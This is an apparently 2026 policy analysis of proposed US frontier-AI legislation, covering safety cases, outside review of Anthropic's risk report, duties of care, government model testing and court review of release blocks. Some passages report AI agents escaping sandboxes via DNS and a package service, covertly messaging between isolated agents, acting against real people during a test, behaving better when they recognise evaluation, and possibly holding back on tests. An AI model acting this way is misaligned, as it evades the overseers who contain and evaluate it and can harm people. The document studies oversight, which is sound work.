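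An incident log would show the secretary how the precautions worked when something went wrong. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20 an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

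A secretary with that log could ask why the last step took so long. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the 35 seconds do not include the time a person or an automated system takes to decide to give the order.

An incident log is limited to what the company noticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's use for danger, which the company had not noticed earlier. The gap led Anthropic to revise its past assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. If the secretary had requested an incident log in the tenth month, it would not have included the gap.

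A safety case would bring these kinds of evidence together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use such arguments. A developer might claim that releasing a model would not materially help anyone make a pathogen. It would then have to support the claim either that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that its safeguards stop people from getting at it, and answer the obvious objections. A reviewer can see which steps rest on tests and which rest on judgment more easily than in a stack of separate documents.

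*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) requires a safety case, by definition, to be valid for a given application in a given operating environment. A safety case for a chatbot therefore would not automatically cover the same model working as an agent with access to a company's network. The secretary would need a new argument when the use changed, even if the model stayed the same.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation of this kind should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers would therefore need it long before release. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability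 brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

OpenAI described its current procedure on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The review covers the model and its safeguards. An internal safety advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders also test the most capable models before release.

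This is a real internal control, and it would give the secretary something specific to ask for. But OpenAI writes the argument, decides what evidence is enough and chooses whether to go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which an independent third party reviews the case before the decision. The secretary's staff could be that third party if they had the expertise to find the weak steps in the argument.

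### METR's check of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives some idea of how far to trust a developer's own evidence, because outsiders later compared the public version with a private one. The disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because AI that helps build its successors could shorten the time people have to find and fix problems.

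Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI plausibly accounts for the difference (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The public version of the August report described a significant speedup, but "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

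The private version was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

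The public version thus understated the acceleration, but it does not appear to be false. A company with an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2 has a strong reason to write "not yet". Under the Senate draft, companies would likewise benefit from describing a close result as a pass if the law or the secretary's guidance set a threshold. The private report also contained doubts that the public one lacked. The secretary would therefore learn much more from a proof request that covered internal documents and raw figures than from one that a developer could answer with its published reports.

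METR's own research shows how much work it takes to check such a claim. For about eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff, but could turn down individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Even with unusual access, METR could not be certain whether the company was above or below a threshold of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

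In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had already warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about Anthropic's February report, that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. A secretary who asked for proof would do better to request measurements and the assumptions behind them.

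The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other developers. A statute could let the secretary see such evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the full report. A binding proof request would give the Commerce Department a similar power without a new political fight each time.

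The terms of an outside review also matter. METR's separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. If developers could answer the secretary with such reviews, the law would have to require that reviewers see more than the company's own write-up and that the company have no veto.

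### Two texts with a duty of reasonable care

California came close to enacting such a duty in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harms". These were mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An earlier version would have required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which critics read as a guarantee.

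SB 1047 also partly defined "reasonable". A court was to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None of these factors was decisive. The attorney general could request the full, unredacted protocol, which is the closest thing in the bill to a request for proof.

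The bill's supporters and critics also argued about whether to enforce the duty before or after harm occurred. Anthropic asked the legislature to rely more on deterrence and less on enforcement before harm. In August 2024 legislators limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Senate draft, as reported, would move back toward enforcement before harm.

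Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on the meaning of "reasonable care". SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no general duty of reasonable care and relies mainly on transparency.

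Senator Blackburn's draft uses similar words for a different purpose. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* reported that chatbot developers would have to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the harm must be tied to how the system is designed to operate. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Blackburn's office uses the broader terms "AI developers" and "AI platforms", but it also limits the duty to harm to users.

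| | SB 1047, as passed | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Mainly developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Chatbot developers |
| Whom it protects | Anyone at risk of a critical harm | Users |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general, in court | The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices |

If a chatbot encouraged a teenager's self-harm, the case would fall under Blackburn's duty but not under SB 1047. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a pathogen, SB 1047 would apply but Blackburn's duty would not, because the victims would not be the chatbot's users. Other parts of Blackburn's draft do address such dangers. Developers would have to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, and Barnes & Thornburg write that people harmed by AI could sue developers for negligence or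 under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

*Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), from the law firm Manatt, calls Blackburn's duty a negligence standard and considers her draft unlikely to advance in its current form. Her wording would also be a poor model for the Senate draft. If Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune copied "harms to users", their bill would not cover most of the people a biological or nuclear attack would kill. SB 1047's duty is much closer to the one Rozen described.

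### Whether "reasonable" is too vague

Opponents of a broad duty can fairly say that a developer would not know before releasing a model whether it had complied. Two careful companies, or two commerce secretaries, could estimate the same risk at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 and disagree about whether a precaution was necessary. An official who disliked a company could call its precautions unreasonable, and the company would have little legal basis for disputing that.

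Congress has already argued over a duty of care for children's safety online. Blackburn's draft includes her Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors. Roll Call reported that a House committee had advanced a version without that duty. Platforms would instead need policies to prevent a shorter list of harms.

The usual argument against fixed rules is that they go out of date, and OpenAI's experience this year supports it. In July, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI's model reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages. The model also used the service as a message board for agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenAI tightened its controls, but in September a model got out through DNS. If Congress had passed a rule in June requiring developers to isolate models during tests, OpenAI could have believed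 in good faith that it was complying.

But a broad duty might not have prevented the July break-in either. If the secretary had asked for proof in June, OpenAI would probably have described the same isolation, and the secretary's staff might well have accepted it. A flexible standard can cover new dangers only after the people who apply it learn about them.

Congress could combine the two approaches, as it did for workplace safety in 1970. The Labor Department issues detailed rules, and employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. An AI law could likewise let the Commerce Department require specific tests and security measures, update them every year, and use the general duty only for dangers that the rules do not yet cover. Developers would then know most of what they had to do. Congress could reduce the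 remaining uncertainty about new dangers by making the department show that a danger was already known and that a workable precaution existed.

Comparing a developer with its peers, as SB 1047 did, is an easier way to keep the standard current. When one company adopts a better safeguard, the others have to explain why they have not. This works badly if all of them lag behind, as most of the tug trade did in *The T. J. Hooper*. That could easily happen with only a few frontier developers.

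## Government auditors and the testing of models

Government auditors could run a model themselves, whereas a request for proof would give the commerce secretary whatever evidence the developer chose to put together. The aide and the lobbyist who described the auditors' power to Rozen spoke of testing companies' "products". If the bill also uses that word, it might not cover models that a company never sells, such as the research model behind July's break-in at Hugging Face.

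Klobuchar's wording, that developers should "work with government experts", would make little practical difference unless a company refused to cooperate, because auditors need the company's engineers either way to set up access, explain the model's tools and fix whatever breaks. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, although they can get one without evidence of a particular violation. The court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms, but AI development is not one of them so far. The bill would therefore need a procedure for refusals, and probably a penalty.

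### Testing by agreement

CAISI already examines models before release. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. It can also test models after release and in classified settings. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model or ignores a bad result.

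Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies, not companies. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". The public release may come later still. Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days.

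The order puts the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the framework. The commerce secretary is only consulted, through the head of NIST. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War, decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their hacking ability. The Senate draft would make testing compulsory and give the leading role to the Commerce Department, which has a minor one in the president's plan.

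The order bars officials from using its testing section as authority to require licensing or preclearance of new models, but Congress can still pass a law that requires more.

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described the tests as cybersecurity assessments that laboratories are invited to join. The framework apparently does not cover biological and nuclear risks, the two that Cruz named. The public cannot easily check this because the White House had not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is also unclear who takes part. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all"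 AI models but did not say which companies had joined.

On September 29, the day Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled, Trump and AI executives signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that it includes independent audits and protections against AI systems unintentionally getting into other systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

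The accord goes further than the June order by covering how companies control their own models as well as what the models can do. But it is only a promise, so a signatory that skipped an audit would not be breaking the law. The nearest thing to enforcement is probably the Federal Trade Commission's power, which applies only sometimes, to act against a company that misleads consumers about its practices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the June order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and this objection also applies to the accord.

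### The dispute over who tests

Senators who want compulsory tests disagree about who should run them. Under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary would reportedly send auditors to do it, and CAISI is the obvious source of those auditors. In September Cantwell wanted the Energy Department's national laboratories to test the most powerful models. She had earlier worked on a bill with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reports that the bill would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories.

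The third option is an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to audit AI developers. A House bill would use private auditors, but Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to do the testing and were pressing for a vote on their own bill in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The national laboratories have knowledge that CAISI would struggle to build. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons, and much of what a tester needs to know about these weapons is secret by law. The laboratories also have staff with security clearances and their own supercomputers. But they belong to the Energy Department. If the bill put them in charge of testing, the commerce secretary would depend on another department for the evidence, and the Senate's energy committee would probably want a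 say in the bill.

CAISI's working relationships with companies help it get access quickly, but they could be a problem for an inspector. The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, and because it depends on companies' goodwill for its voluntary work, it may hesitate to send them a damaging report.

Private auditors could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, and several could work at the same time. The usual worry is that the developer picks and pays its auditor. Accounting firms have long had this conflict of interest, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the company collapsed. A law could reduce the problem by having the government assign auditors or letting it withdraw their licenses.

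By October Cantwell had moved toward a mix of government and third-party roles. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a Democratic press release, says that NIST should write the safety standards and that developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet those standards. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while third parties might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

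This seems sensible, and CAISI already partly works this way. Its TRAINS Taskforce brings in specialists from other agencies, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories were members when the government set it up in 2024. So laboratory scientists could take part in the testing under any of these plans. The harder disagreement is over who chooses the tests, sees the results first and signs the report.

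### An audit from access to report

If a developer planned to release a model on March 1 and the secretary sent auditors at the end of January, the auditors would first need access to the right version. The version customers get has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that screen questions and answers. According to CAISI's announcement, developers frequently supply models with those safeguards reduced or removed.

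The auditors need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Testing it without safeguards shows what the model can do, and so what a thief who stole its weights or a user who got around its filters could do with it. Testing it with safeguards shows how hard they are to get around. If a law gave auditors only the public version, they might mistake a model that refuses to answer for one that lacks the knowledge.

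The tests would differ by risk:

- **Biological.** Testers can ask the model to fix a failed laboratory procedure, or compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet. They normally use harmless organisms or written plans as substitutes for dangerous pathogens.
- **Nuclear.** The important questions and the correct answers are often classified, so people with clearances have to write and grade them. The developer might learn that its model had failed without being allowed to see the questions.
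- **Cyber.** Testers can set the model loose on a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and see whether it reaches a target. They can also give it separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in one program.

The cyber tests usually have the clearest results, because the model either breaks in or fails to. Comparisons between groups of people are much noisier. If 18 of 50 novices complete a biological task with the model's help and 10 of 50 do so without it, the model seems to raise the success rate by 16 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 33 points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 7 to 25 points, but recruiting and supervising 400 people before March 1 would be difficult.

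Next the auditors would compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without a person's help. The first is to find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Even this careful definition leaves room for argument about what counts as "many" or "hardened." If the law borrowed the NSA's threshold from the June order, developers could ask the government whether a model met it, but outsiders could not check the answer.

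The auditors would report to the secretary. A useful report would include which version they tested, how many attempts they made, what help the model had, and how sure they were. The secretary would then have to relate the result to the duty of care. A capability test alone cannot show a breach, because a developer whose model could help make a pathogen might still have taken reasonable precautions if its safeguards were good enough. The developer should have a chance to answer the report before the secretary acts on it, since a setup mistake can change a result.

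### The UK institute's test of three OpenAI models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a good example of such a test on December 1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes three OpenAI models' attempts to break into Zero Energy, a simulated network. The network imitates the systems of a company that does sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

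AISI left no deliberate way into Zero Energy, although designers of cyber ranges often plant a series of weaknesses for the model to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by the institute's cyber team, says the network's design had gone through a security review and an analysis of likely threats. The models had to find a route the designers did not know about.

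| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 successes in 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 successes in 12 runs |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 per run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

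The test conditions favored the models because AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI warns that the results do not reflect what the models do in public use, but it thinks they support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. I would read that rating with the lack of defenders in mind, because real companies with well-protected networks usually have people who respond to alarms.

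The 12 successes are strong evidence within those conditions. If p is the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in a run, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p^12, which is below 5 percent unless p is at least 0.78. This gives 95 percent confidence that the model would succeed in more than three quarters of runs on this network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience now.

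GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it is safe, because a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail 12 times in a row more than a quarter of the time. With such a model, a criminal could spend $8,400 on 50 attempts at $168 each and have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor would need 29 failures in a row to rule out a 10 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence.

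The choice of test also affects how large a change looks. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security evaluator Irregular, found a more gradual improvement on tasks involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. A secretary who saw only one of these results might decide differently from one who saw both.

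### Models that recognize tests and results that age

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. AISI encountered this problem while following up on one of its own tests from July, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, though this was not part of their task. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. Attack rates alone don't show whether the models had become safer or behaved better because they thought someone was watching.

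A model that fails a test might have held back. This is less of a concern for a result like GPT-6.2 Astra's, because a model cannot fake a break-in that the testers can verify. Auditors can look for signs of holding back by reading the model's reasoning, or by training it on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps, but they would need deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

Tests can also cause harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. A Commerce Department team that made the same mistake would also have to pause testing, and the bill would need to settle whether developers could release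 models in the meantime.

Even a well-run test soon goes out of date. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's easier network, which has 32 steps. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that the next best model completed 16 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By December, two models were finishing a much harder network, Zero Energy, every time. Zero Energy can still identify models weaker than these two, but it cannot rank stronger ones, so AISI will need another network. An auditor might also have to retest a cleared model after its developer gives it better tools.

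### CAISI's staff and budget

Running a test can be cheap. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000. Most of the money goes to the people who design the network, check the results and build a new test when models become too capable for the last one.

CAISI's announcement of the May agreements includes no current staff or budget figures, and Reuters reported no funding for the auditors in the Senate draft. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023.

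If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including computing and overhead, $100 million would pay for 250 people. That might be enough to test the main models of a handful of developers, especially if the national laboratories did the nuclear work. $10 million would pay for 25 people, and two large releases in the same month could occupy all of them. Hiring would be hard in either case, because ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000 and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress could allow higher pay for these jobs, as it has for some financial regulators.

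Later bills propose 45 days of government access or evaluators placed inside companies, and both would need the same scarce specialists. If the law set a deadline and let a developer release its model once it passed, an understaffed office would approve models by default. If the developer had to wait for the auditors to finish, the shortage could delay a release for months, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

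## The power to block a release and the challenge in court

Under the Senate draft, the government could block a model's release after a bad audit result, and the developer could challenge the block in federal court. According to Rozen, the negotiators had not settled how far the government's power would go. It is not known whether that power would also cover withdrawing a model that customers already use.

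Rozen described the courts' role in two ways in the September 11 article. In the first sentence, Rozen wrote that the courts would be involved "if the U.S. government wants to block" a release, which suggests that officials would have to go to a judge first. Later, Rozen wrote that companies could "challenge that decision", which suggests that an official would decide and the company could then sue. Anthropic's reported objection to an "ongoing injunction power" fits the first version better, because only courts issue injunctions. The negotiators may have moved from one version to the other.

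### An injunction or an order

Under federal law, some agencies seek a court order to block an action, while others can block it themselves. The Federal Trade Commission usually asks a federal judge for an injunction when it wants to stop a merger. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 by emergency order, without asking a judge, and the planes stayed on the ground for 20 months.

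| | The government asks a judge for an injunction | An official issues an order and the company appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to persuade the court | The government | The company |
| The model in the meantime | The developer may release it until a judge forbids it | The model stays blocked unless a court suspends the order |
| Time needed to stop a release | Days | Hours |
| Time until a final ruling | Months or longer, if there is a trial | Usually months |

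A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial, normally considers four things: whether the government is likely to win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and what the public interest requires. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal labor agency had to pass this ordinary test because Congress had not clearly written an easier one. The Senate draft could include an easier test.

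A company that appeals an official's order and wants it suspended during the appeal faces nearly the same four questions, but now the company must show that it is likely to win. Most of these cases depend on uncertain predictions, so which side must persuade the court could decide many of them.

### A failed biological test under each design

Suppose the auditors from the previous section finish on February 19, ten days before the planned release on March 1. In their test, which had 50 novices in each group, the model seemed to raise the success rate by 16 percentage points. Suppose also that the law counts a model as unsafe if it raises the rate by at least 20 points. With a sample this small and no other evidence, the chance that the true increase is at least 20 points is about one in three.

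If the government needs an injunction, its lawyers file suit on February 22. On February 24, the judge issues a temporary order keeping the model off the market until a hearing. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it. At the hearing on March 8, the government's expert presents the test, and the developer's lawyers point out that the result falls short of the legal threshold and that the auditors had switched off the safeguards. A one-in-three chance does not make the government likely to win, so the judge refuses the injunction on March 10. The developer releases its model the next day, ten days late.

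If the commerce secretary can issue the order, it blocks the model on February 22. The secretary writes that a one-in-three chance is too high when the harm could be a pandemic. The developer asks an appeals court to suspend the order, but the court refuses in mid-March because the developer cannot show that it is likely to win. The court hears the case in June and rules in August.

The ruling would probably depend on whether the statute lets the secretary block a model that "exceeds" the threshold or one that "could exceed" it. The developer has a strong case under the first wording, but the order probably stands under the second. Even if the developer wins, the model may stay blocked, because courts often send a badly explained order back to the agency, which can issue it again with better reasons.

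The same test result delays the release by ten days under one design and by more than five months under the other. But in this example there is a one-in-three chance that the model really is as dangerous as the law says, and the injunction design allows its release. A later order could still stop most of the harm if the developer is selling access through its own servers, but nobody can undo the mistake once it has published the weights. This is a good argument for treating the two kinds of release differently, though the press reports don't show whether the draft does.

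### Arbitrary action and the meaning of "unsafe"

An appeals court would review how the department reached its decision, not repeat the biological test. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court explained that this standard requires an agency to look at the relevant evidence, consider the important aspects of the problem and give reasons that fit the evidence. A court could therefore set aside an order that ignored the developer's safeguards.

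The official still has an advantage on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, also from 1983, the court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A prediction of how much an untried model would help a terrorist closely fits that description.

Courts give much less deference to an agency's reading of the law. From 1984 they generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If the Senate draft banned models that "materially" increase a risk and the secretary read this as any measurable increase, a judge would decide independently what "materially" means.

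Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by letting the secretary block a model "that the secretary determines to be unsafe". A court would then mainly check that the secretary had stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly. This wording would shift much power from judges to the Commerce Department, so it may well be among the points the negotiators were still discussing.

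A developer can sue over a block, but people who sue because the secretary did not block a model will usually lose. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. A secretary who was too lenient would therefore answer mostly to Congress and the voters.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

A developer would probably also argue that a block violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is harder to make for model weights, which are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument or an instruction. A model's text output looks more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output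 was protected speech.

If release is speech, Congress's choice of design matters a lot. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court and prove its case, and allowed it to hold up a film only briefly before a judge ruled. An injunction would fit those conditions fairly well, but a secretary's order that stayed in force until the company won an appeal would not. The government could answer that *Freedman* applies to censorship of content, while a release block concerns what a product can do. That answer is weaker when the danger is that the model will explain how to make a pathogen.

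The nearest precedent for banning the publication of dangerous instructions is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though courts rarely forbid publication in advance. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

*TikTok v. Garland*, decided on January 17, 2025, shows how the Supreme Court handles a national-security restriction on a product that millions of people use to communicate. Congress had banned American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The court assumed without deciding that the ban raised a First Amendment question. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech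 and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The court found that the ban served to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, and upheld it without dissent.

The TikTok ruling gives the government some support, because the justices deferred to its predictions about what China might do even though it had little direct evidence that China had already done it. But most AI disputes would differ from that case in two ways. Congress named TikTok in the law, whereas under the Senate draft an official would choose the model. The justices also relied heavily on a foreign adversary's control of TikTok, and that reasoning does not apply to OpenAI or Google.

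In the TikTok case, the government also gave the court classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see, and the court decided without considering it. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of leaving it out. A judge in an AI case might find it harder to set classified evidence aside, because all the evidence that a model can help design a nuclear weapon could be classified. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned wind farm company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. The Senate draft could go further and let lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence too.

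The TikTok litigation was fast by court standards because Congress sent challenges directly to an appeals court, but it still took more than eight months from TikTok's lawsuit to the final ruling. On January 20 Trump ordered a 75-day delay in enforcement, which he later extended several times. The ban therefore depended on the administration's willingness to enforce it, even though Congress had passed it and the Supreme Court had upheld it.

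### Trump's claim that existing powers are enough

According to Roll Call, Trump posted on September 14, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The same day, he said the administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, Associated Press).

Criminal law does little here because prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken the law. Trump's second remark may refer to the events of June, which are much better evidence for the claim.

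At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive under the export control laws to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Tech Policy Press explains that the company could not reliably screen users by nationality. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening, so the export control had the effect of recalling a commercial product.

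According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials gave only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's account, and the government has not published its own evidence.

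On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had also added a safeguard against the technique. Lutnick had blocked a model, negotiated conditions and lifted the block within 18 days, without a judge or a new statute.

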